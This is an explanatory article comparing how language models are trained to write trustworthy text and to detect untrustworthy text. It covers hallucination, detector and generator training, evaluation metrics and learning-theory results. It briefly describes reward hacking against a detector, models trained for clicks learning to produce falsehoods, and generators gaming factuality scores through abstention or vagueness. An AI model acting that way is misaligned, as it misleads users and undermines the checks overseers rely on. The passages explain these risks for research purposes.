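# Training language models to write trustworthy text versus training them to detect untrustworthy text

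## Detecting untrustworthy text and writing trustworthy text: the two training tasks

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People use these models to write answers to medical questions, summaries of contracts and reviews of research. They also use them to check whether a finished passage is trustworthy. Developers train models for both tasks, but each task requires a different kind of training.

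A *detector* is a model, a prompt or a small classifier that labels or scores the trustworthiness of finished text. Automatic fact checkers are detectors. A *generator* is a language model used to write text. One network can do both, though it may do one better than the other. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. Most researchers expect writing to be harder.

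Both kinds of training address *hallucination*, in which a model makes a plausible statement that is false or that its sources do not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

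### What "trustworthy" covers

The word covers four properties, and a text can have some of them without the others.

Text is *factual* if it agrees with the world, and *faithful* if it is supported by the documents the model was working from, whether or not those documents are right. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates unfaithfulness with machine-written summaries. One source reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives 2021. This is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. Another summary adds that China has already begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which its source never mentions. This is an extrinsic hallucination, and it may well be true, so a sentence can be factual without being faithful. A faithful summary of a mistaken document will be false.

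*Calibration* is agreement between the confidence a model states or implies and how often it is right. About 70% of the claims a calibrated model makes at 70% confidence are true. *Abstention* is the extreme case of low confidence, where the model declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

The last property is checkable citation. A citation is *correct* if the cited passage supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the model also relied on that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) suggests testing faithfulness by altering the relevant information in the cited document and seeing whether the answer changes. Even correctness is not guaranteed. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to existing works that three models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited work fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported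 it in 47%, and was the wrong paper in 16% (a second automatic judge put that last share at 11%).

### Training a detector

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They gave a generator thousands of fact-seeking prompts and asked for as many names, dates and other specifics as possible, which produces many mistakes. A stronger model with web search then picked out the people, places, dates and citations in each answer and marked each one as supported or not. They labeled each token (a word or piece of a word) 1 if it belonged to a hallucinated item and 0 otherwise.

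The simplest of their detectors is a linear probe. It takes the numbers that the generator computes internally at each token, forms a weighted sum of them, and squeezes the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy between p and the label y:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If a date is fabricated, the loss is 0.11 when the probe gives p = 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives p = 0.1. The detector does not have to supply the right date. Obeso and colleagues added a second loss term for the highest-scoring token in each item, since a phrase like "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits.

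The labels used to train a detector need not be perfect, though their errors limit how accurately anyone can measure its performance. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of 50 items. In a test with 904 errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items.

Labels can also come from adding errors to text on purpose. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to construct realistic factual errors and trained small detectors on them to check whether a document supports a claim. The best detector, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. The detection task is attractive partly because anyone who can introduce a controlled error into a true sentence gets a labelled example with almost no extra work.

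### Training a generator

A generator is trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in an enormous collection of text, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The loss is again cross-entropy, but the target is now the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one such model with a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller dataset chosen to shape the model's behaviour. In its basic form, supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists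 of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers that the model learns to imitate token by token.

Developers can also train a model on *preference pairs*, each made of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. The training makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built such pairs automatically. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, ran a fact checker on all ten, and kept the pair with the largest difference in the share of supported claims. They also required the two answers to be similar in length, because true answers tend to be shorter, since they lack the false sentences, and a model trained on pairs of unequal length can learn just to be brief.

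In *reinforcement learning* the model tries things out. It writes answers of its own, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *policy* is the generator while it undergoes this training: formally, a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. The *reward* r(x, y) is the number that training pushes up, and it may come from a human, a rule or a detector. The usual objective is to maximise

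E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement costs. Without it the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to do this. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal, so a generator can't learn from a question it gets wrong every time.

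### How the supervision differs

| | Detector | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | a finished text, sometimes with a source | a prompt |
| Returns | a label or a score | one text among very many |
| Acceptable outputs per example | usually one | many |
| Origin of the training texts | a collection fixed in advance | in reinforcement learning, the generator's own latest samples |
| Laziest strategy | flag everything, or nothing | write little, or nothing |

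The most basic difference is that a label marks a text as bad without supplying a better one. In the birthday example, rejecting one wrong date leaves 364 others, only one of which is right. Longer texts have far more alternatives. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 strings of 200 tokens. A generator has to put nearly all of its probability on the acceptable strings, which implicitly classifies every candidate as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues formalized this relation between generation and classification in a theorem.

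Demonstrations do supply a better text, but only one of many that would be good. Imitation training takes a single biography of Marie Curie, for example, as the target and penalises departures from it, including those that are equally true. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) studied a less obvious defect, which is that a human-written answer may contain facts the model never properly absorbed in pretraining. A model cannot learn much about the world from a few thousand demonstrations, but it can learn from them to state specifics confidently whether or not it knows them. The paper found that a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could consistently recall only 79% of the factual claims in a standard set of demonstrations, so by that measure about a fifth of the factual content would train the model to guess.

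A single score for a whole response also doesn't identify which sentence was responsible for it. Lambert contrasts this kind of feedback with imitation, where every token has its own target. If an answer contains 49 true claims and one false one, and the only feedback is a low score, training makes all 50 less likely. The false claim stands out from the true ones only over many samples. Some methods score each sentence separately, which helps but requires much more checking.

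Length makes this worse, because each added claim is another chance for error. If an answer makes 50 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole answer is free of error is only about 36% (0.98^50). For 95% of such answers to be free of error, the generator would need to be right on 99.9% of claims. Real errors cluster, since a model that has confused two people with the same name will get several facts wrong together, so more answers are error-free than this calculation suggests. Part of the contrast with detectors also arises because researchers usually score a detector claim by claim. A detector with the same accuracy per claim would be just as unlikely to judge all 50 correctly.

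The texts being judged also change while a policy is trained, whereas a detector learns from a fixed collection. Preference pairs gathered early in training may contain mistakes the policy no longer makes, and a detector trained on those mistakes may miss the new ones. Obeso and colleagues have mixed evidence on how much this matters. Their probes worked well on the outputs of models other than the ones they came from, but probes trained only on short answers did poorly on long ones. Neither test involved a generator being trained to raise the probe's score. That would be a harsher test because it favours *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose.

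Finally, a generator can avoid errors by making no claims. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no mistakes. Vagueness works nearly as well, since "sometime in autumn" is safer than a date, and stating one safe fact is safer than stating fifty. Supervision that only punishes falsehood therefore pushes the model towards short, empty answers, so its designer has to specify how much a true and useful detail is worth. A detector's designer must also weigh missed errors against false alarms, but testing the detector on both good and bad text reveals that trade-off immediately.

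### How researchers score each task

The most common measure of a detector's performance is *AUROC* (often just AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad text worse than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On long answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, an older method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. Scores also vary a great deal with the kind of text. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering many settings, the detector PRISM scored 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.52 on computer code, even though the same model generated the text.

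AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but misleading as a guide to their practical use. *Recall* is the share of bad items that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Suppose a detector has the error rates of the labelling procedure described above, 81% recall and 16% false alarms, and is applied to the 50-claim answer, which contains one false claim on average. It would probably catch the false claim, but it would also flag about eight of the 49 true ones. Its precision would then be around 9%, and a reader who followed up every flag would mostly be confirming true statements.

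Benchmarks for support checkers tend to use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The main benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets with human labels. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reached 79.5% on the benchmark's 29,320 test claims, above every published average as of mid-November 2026, where guessing would give 50%. Checking a claim against a supplied document is therefore still unsolved, with an error rate of about one in five.

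Evaluating a generator takes at least two numbers, because a model can easily do well on either one alone. For questions with short answers, *coverage* is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, and another answers all 100 and gets 25 wrong. The first has a lower selective risk (10% against 25%), but the second gives 21 more correct answers. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

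For long answers, researchers split the text into single claims and check each one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its precision is S/T. Nobody can count all the facts an answer might have contained, so recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is a fixed number of claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and S measures the level of detail. When K is 20, an answer with a single claim, which is supported, has perfect precision but an F1@K of 0.10, while an answer with 49 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.98 and an F1@K of 0.99.

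A small scoring convention can affect a result more than the quality being measured. Becker and colleagues report a score that counts a refusal as fully supported. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on demonstrations stripped of facts the model could not recall, and asked each model for 500 biographies. With the stripped demonstrations, the score rose from 34 to 76, but refusals rose from 4 to 252. Among the biographies the models wrote, the share of supported claims rose from 36% to 56%, while the number of supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the training made the model more cautious and did not improve its writing at equal coverage.

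The usual checkers also give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues found that removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. When they retrained five published factuality methods on one base model, they saw almost no significant improvement over it. Switching the evidence source, the recall budget or the judging model changed the scores more than any of the five methods did. A generator's score comes from a detector, so it includes the detector's mistakes.

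### Early proposals for truthful models

Much of the early interest in truthful generators came from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote *Truthful AI* (2021) when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. They worried less about its mistakes than about later systems that developers would train to increase clicks or sales, and that would learn to produce whatever falsehoods achieved this.

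They distinguished truthfulness, which means stating what is true, from honesty, which means stating what one believes. They preferred truthfulness as a standard, partly because it can be checked without settling what a machine believes, and partly because a system under pressure to state a falsehood could meet a standard of honesty by coming to believe it. Since no system can be right about everything, they proposed a ban on *negligent falsehoods*, statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. For training, they suggested imitation of curated and annotated texts, and reinforcement learning on human judgements of truth. They expected both methods to become inadequate once systems surpassed their human judges, and listed more transparent systems and debate between models as ideas for what might follow.

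Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, made this into a research programme in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He argued that making language models truthful would be good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability. In both problems, the system has to stay competitive, rare failures matter, and human approval is an imperfect guide. Negligent falsehoods suited the purpose because they reflect a failure of alignment rather than a lack of knowledge. In the terms used above, they are errors that a good detector of the time would have caught but the generator still wrote.

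Hilton thought that training on human judgements would achieve a fair amount, though he already saw signs of its limits in WebGPT, OpenAI's early model that searched the web and gave references. His tentative target was that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should not be negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers should fail to get one from it within ten messages. If each claim in the 50-claim answer independently had a 99.9% chance of meeting that standard, about one such answer in twenty would still contain a negligent falsehood. That estimate excludes errors that no system at the time could have spotted.

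## What learning theory proves about which task is harder

One set of results in learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples, suggests that writing valid text is harder than detecting invalid text, and another suggests the opposite. Kalai and colleagues showed how to convert any generator into a classifier of valid and invalid text, and proved that a well-calibrated generator errs at least about twice as often as that classifier. Other theorists, working in a framework from the 1960s, proved that an algorithm can learn to write valid text from examples under very weak assumptions, but usually cannot learn from the same examples whether a given generator makes mistakes. Both sets of proofs are correct, and they don't conflict because they make different assumptions about what information the learner has and what it must do.

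### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues consider a finite set of plausible strings, divided into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. A *base model*, which has been pretrained but not trained further, gives each string x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. The training text has a distribution p, which they assume is free of errors. Real training text contains errors, which they expect to raise the error rate.

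They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training text, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The task is to tell them apart, and a coin flip would get half of them wrong. Their classifier is just the base model with a cut-off: it accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of examples this classifier gets wrong, then

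err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 puts the two error rates on one scale. A classifier with no information is wrong half the time, while a generator with no information can be wrong nearly every time. The factor therefore does not mean that writing is twice as hard. The term |V|/|E| is small wherever wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of strings above the cut-off. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between how often the model writes a string from A and how often such a string appears in the training text. Anyone with samples of both the model's output and the training text can estimate δ. Keeping δ small is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it involves only one threshold.

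Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model writes strings from A more often than they appear in the training text, lowering all their probabilities by a common factor and raising the others to compensate would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling has size δ. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, δ must be zero wherever the loss is at a minimum.

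The proof of the inequality is short and has two parts:

- **Errors that the classifier accepts.** Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the generator writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **Valid strings that the classifier rejects.** Twice their share of the test equals the total probability that the training text puts below the cut-off. The model's own total below the cut-off is the same, give or take δ. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.

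Adding the two parts gives the bound.

The birthday question shows how close the bound can come to the model's true error rate. V holds one date and E holds 364. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Valid examples make up half the test and the classifier gets them all wrong, so err_iiv = 1/2. Nothing is above the cut-off, so δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

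Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know" and this counts as a valid answer. Then |V| is 2, and the model never errs. The classifier still rejects every date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. But if the training text always gives a date, it never contains the model's answer, so δ = 1. The bound drops to −2/364, so it no longer limits how low the error rate can be. Miscalibration allows a low error rate but doesn't guarantee one. A model that always gives the same wrong date also has δ = 1, and it is wrong every time.

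A calibrated generator that rarely errs can be used as a classifier that rarely errs, so where classification is impossible, accurate calibrated writing is impossible too. The theorem doesn't cover the reverse, and using a classifier to generate text can take too much computation. With a perfect classifier, you could find a person's birthday by testing at most 365 dates, but you couldn't find a good essay by testing every essay-length string.

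The inequality is weak evidence about how well a separately trained detector would do, for two reasons. First, in the birthday example, the model has no more information when judging than when writing. It performs at chance in both roles, but chance is 1/2 for a yes-or-no question and 1/365 for a date. Second, the classifier is tested on random errors, while a detector in use has to catch the errors that a particular generator tends to make. A cut-off on the generator's own probabilities works worst on those errors, because the generator assigns high probability to the mistakes it often makes.

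### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the *singleton rate* to estimate how often a base model will face a question whose answer it has no way of knowing. This rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. They consider facts with no pattern, where each right answer is random and independent of the others. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

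Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight by constructing an algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data, including the singletons, and errs only on people it has never seen. The bound therefore doesn't mean that models forget facts they saw once. Singletons matter because they indicate how many unseen people there are. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

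In full, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c (364 for a birthday). With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time, and the memorising algorithm errs at most 20.0% of the time. The guarantee needs a lot of data, though. With a million examples, the term in N alone takes off 12 percentage points.

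An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), left out prompts and abstentions but explains the cause well. Its example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up whole sentences like this one, nearly all of them will be false. A calibrated model has to write such sentences about as often as people do, and nothing in its training data shows which of the new ones are true. If half of the sentences of this kind in the training data appear only once, about half of those the model writes will be false.

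The argument doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model too small to store all the titles. The argument doesn't cover arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for unfaithful summaries, because the source is there to check against.

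Some errors come from the model's design and would persist with unlimited data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s, which predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability as it would if the sentence began with "He". If the "She" and "He" versions are equally common, the model will be wrong half the time, whatever that probability is. A better model removes this sort of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly.

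### Why true examples are not enough

All these bounds concern models that imitate their training text. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch* that no method, whether or not it imitates, can in general learn from the same text to avoid errors if it must pick from a fixed set of models, even when there are only two.

Their construction treats the numbers between 0 and 1 as statements. In one possible world, the true statements are all the numbers in the lower half and a finite number of scattered points in the upper half. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half of the training examples come from the lower half and half from the upper. With enough scattered points, a sample from one world looks just like a sample from the other. The learner must choose between a model that writes random numbers from the lower half and one that writes random numbers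 from the upper half. In one of these worlds, any learning method picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and then practically everything the model writes is false, even though all of its training data was true.

A learner can always avoid errors by repeating its training examples, but then it writes nothing new. Wu and colleagues show that a learner free to produce any model can do better than repetition if the facts are known to belong to a simple enough family. The family is simple enough if it has finite *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of statements for which the family allows every combination of true and false. Birthdays with no pattern are a bad case, because any combination of dates is possible.

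### Writing, naming and judging in the limit

The other body of theory begins with Mark Gold's 1967 model of language learning. A "language" in this model is a set of strings, and here it can stand for the set of all true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The list may be infinite, but it must be *countable*, meaning that every candidate has a numbered place on it. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one by one in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. The learner sees no examples of errors, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right.

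Theorists have studied three tasks in this setting:

- **Identification.** After each new string, the learner names the language it thinks is K. This was Gold's problem.
- **Generation.** After each new string, the learner writes a string from K that has not yet appeared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, introduced this task.
- **Detection.** The learner examines a generator, represented by the set G of everything it might write, and decides whether G contains anything outside K. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added this one.

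In each case the learner succeeds *in the limit* if it is right from some point onwards. That point can come arbitrarily late, and the learner need not be able to determine when it has reached it.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate detection with multiples. Let Lᵢ be the set of all multiples of i, and suppose the adversary picks the even numbers. A generator that writes multiples of 4 never errs, so the detector should eventually approve it. A generator that writes multiples of 3 will sometimes write 3 or 9, so the detector should eventually reject it. In this collection a detector can succeed. The greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far settles at 2 once the number 2 has appeared, which identifies K, and the detector can then compare the generator's output with K. (Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as one that has no detector.)

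A slightly richer collection makes identification impossible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use sets of evenly spaced whole numbers, some running upwards forever from a starting point and others running forever in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "everything from 0 up", because K may be that set. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so K is the set of all whole numbers, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

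Writing new members of K is easy in the same collection. If the learner has seen 3 and 10, then 17, 24, 31 and so on must belong to K, whichever candidate K is.

The adversary can defeat detection with the same strategy. Suppose a generator might write any whole number, including negatives. It errs if K starts at 0, but not if K contains all whole numbers. Each time the detector concludes that the generator errs, the adversary reveals one more negative number. In the end K contains all whole numbers, so the generator never erred, yet the detector rejected it infinitely often.

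In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. The single number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the second collection, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in the candidate that starts at its smallest number. Few interesting collections meet Angluin's condition.

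Generation needs no such condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can generate in the limit from every countable collection. At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates and discards any that the revealed strings contradict. It then keeps each remaining candidate that is a subset of all the remaining ones before it. The kept candidates form a chain, each a subset of the one before, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the last. Eventually K is in the chain for good and every later member is a subset of K, so every string the algorithm outputs from then on is valid, even though it never identifies which member is K. The subset test is needed because a learner that used the first uncontradicted candidate could get stuck on one that contains all of K plus invalid strings, which true examples never contradict.

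Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection from true examples alone is possible for exactly the collections of languages that allow identification. A learner that can identify the true language, K, can compare a generator's output with it. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify K by running the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a generator. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that contains strings outside K, and the examples eventually include a string missing from any candidate that lacks part of K. The first candidate to survive both tests is K.

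Detection is provably possible for every countable collection of languages if errors are labelled. In this setting, the adversary has to reveal every string, correctly labelled true or false. The detector approves the generator until it sees a string labelled "false" that the generator could write.

The negative result is narrow because it concerns a detector that must judge everything a generator might ever write. A detector that judges one fixed statement can always succeed in the limit from true examples. It answers "false" until the statement appears among the examples, then switches to "true". This method would be useless in practice, but it shows that the impossibility proof doesn't cover a detector's ordinary job of scoring one finished text.

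The positive result is also weak, because the detector does not generalise and instead relies on someone labelling one of the generator's errors. Karbasi and colleagues present the theorem as support for training with human feedback, but that support is loose because no real project labels every possible statement. They also leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it could still work if some were wrong.

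### The cost of covering everything

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may end up writing from a smaller and smaller part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) also require *breadth*, meaning that the generator should eventually be able to write every string of K that it has not seen, and nothing else. They prove that no generator in a large class can achieve this for a collection that does not allow identification. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time with finite computation per token, as today's language models do.

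The whole-number example shows why. Suppose the generator has seen 0, 1, 2 and 3. If K starts at 0, writing −5 is an error, but if K contains all whole numbers, being unable to write −5 is a failure of breadth. The generator therefore has to solve the same problem that the detector could not. Allowing it to miss any finite number of strings does not help, at least if the set of strings it can write eventually stops changing.

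Kalavasis and colleagues show that adding labelled false examples to the true ones also makes generation with full breadth possible for every countable collection. If breadth is not required, true examples alone are enough, and when examples are drawn at random, the probability of ending up with a faulty generator falls exponentially as the sample grows.

How hard it is to generate with breadth depends a good deal on how breadth is defined. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found that an algorithm can generate exhaustively from some collections that no algorithm can identify. Allowing a few errors can make this possible. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them. No finite sample can show whether a number is missing, but a generator that writes every positive whole number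 makes at most one error.

Partial coverage is much easier. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) proves that for any countable collection, an algorithm can cover at least half of K while making only finitely many errors. "Half" means that if you list K in a fixed order, then in the long run at least half of every initial stretch consists of strings that the algorithm ever writes. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the algorithm gets to them. The paper also considers an adversary that reveals only part of K, which is closer to real training data. If that part has density α in K, the algorithm can still cover α/2 of K.

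In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang let a generator keep making errors forever in a limited fraction of its steps. For every error rate β above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which β is the lowest possible rate. They also show that for any such β and any α from 0 to 1/2, some collection has a lowest possible error rate of β and a greatest possible coverage of α. A generator for one of those collections cannot increase its coverage by making more errors, so trading accuracy for coverage is not always possible.

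This hierarchy exists only for *uncountable* collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. For countable collections, a finite number of errors is always enough. Patternless facts can form uncountable collections. If there are infinitely many people and each could have any birthday, the possible worlds are uncountable, and an adversary that settles each birthday only after the learner has guessed can make every guess wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some uncountable collections, an adversary can prevent any algorithm from ever writing a correct string. The guarantee that generation is always possible therefore does not cover the kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues had in mind.

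### How the two sets of results fit together

For countable collections, the results in the limit are as follows.

| Task | True examples only | Every string labelled true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing new valid strings | Always possible (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | Always possible |
| Write every valid string and no errors | Impossible for token-by-token models unless identification is possible (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Always possible (Kalavasis and colleagues) |
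| Decide whether a generator ever errs | Impossible unless identification is possible (Karbasi and colleagues) | Always possible (Karbasi and colleagues) |

Detection looks harder than writing only if you compare a detector that has no examples of errors with a generator that can stick to whatever is safe (the top and bottom rows of the middle column). A generator that has to cover everything faces much the same obstacle as the detector, and labelled errors remove that obstacle for both.

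Kalai and colleagues make the opposite choices. They include labelled errors in the classification problem and require the generator to stay calibrated. Calibration requires breadth, because the generator must spread its probability over valid text roughly as the training data does. Under those conditions, writing is at least as hard as classifying.

The theorems do not conflict even when they apply to the same generator. Suppose a generator has identified one safe string and writes nothing else. It meets Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of success, at least until the adversary reveals that string. Its error rate is zero, and its δ is close to 1 because it always writes a string that the training text seldom contains, so the inequality of Kalai and colleagues also holds. Always abstaining works in the same way, so the task is easy for a generator that may abstain as often as it likes.

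Which task is harder depends on whether the learner has labelled errors, whether the generator must cover the whole range of valid text, and whether it may abstain. In practice, conditions favour detection, because developers can usually get labelled errors, sometimes by planting them, and their users want answers to most questions. This advantage is weakest for new, unlabelled kinds of error, and it disappears for facts on which neither the generator nor the detector has information.

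### What the theorems leave open about finished models

People mostly use models that have been through *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense.

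Post-training can move real models in that direction, since it need not minimise cross-entropy on ordinary text. In OpenAI's own tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A larger δ weakens the lower bound but does not necessarily reduce errors. Whether errors fall depends on what post-training rewards, and the usual grading rewards guessing.

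The results in the limit are even further from finished models, because they allow unlimited computation and assume that every statement is simply true or false. For most collections, they also give no bound on how many examples the learner needs before it is sure to be right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove such a bound for generation when the list of candidates is finite, but identification has none even then. For example, if the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", no number of even-length examples shows which is right, but a generator that writes only even-length strings is safe either way.

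Karbasi and colleagues argue that impossibility in such an idealised setting suggests that the real problem is even harder. That is reasonable if real detectors have no more information than the idealised one, but many can search the web, read a source document or examine the generator's internal activity. They also have to judge only the text in front of them. None of these theorems predicts how large the gap between judging and writing will be in a particular trained model.

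## How well models verify facts compared with how well they state them

Only testing can show whether a particular model judges facts better than it states them. A fair comparison is hard because a guess is more likely to be right when judging a fact than when stating one. In the birthday example, a model that knew nothing would still score nearly 50 points higher at judging dates than at stating them.

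### Three kinds of gap

Researchers have used the term "generation-verification gap" for several different things. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three:

- **Factual.** This is the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to remember a name but pick it out of a list.
- **Computational.** Some problems take much more work to solve than to check. A large Sudoku is one example.
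- **Aesthetic.** People can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and a language model can prefer a stronger model's text to its own without being able to match it. Nobody can measure this kind of gap objectively.

Evidence about one kind of task may not apply to another. A model that can check a Sudoku solution can, with enough time, solve the puzzle by trial and error, but it cannot work out a person's birthday this way if the date never appeared in its training data.

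For factual gaps, Davidson and colleagues define the generation utility U_G as the average probability that the model gives the right answer. The verification utility combines two abilities:

U_V = (1 − α) · P(accepts a right answer) + α · P(rejects a wrong answer)

Here α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. A model that always says "no" scores α, and one that always says "yes" scores 1 − α. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the larger of the two from U_V to get a corrected utility, U_V − max(α, 1 − α). If one proposal in ten is wrong, a verifier has to score above 90% for its corrected utility to be positive. With α = 0.5, U_V is the balanced accuracy described earlier. The score also depends on which wrong answers are proposed, since "banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

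### Teaching models invented facts

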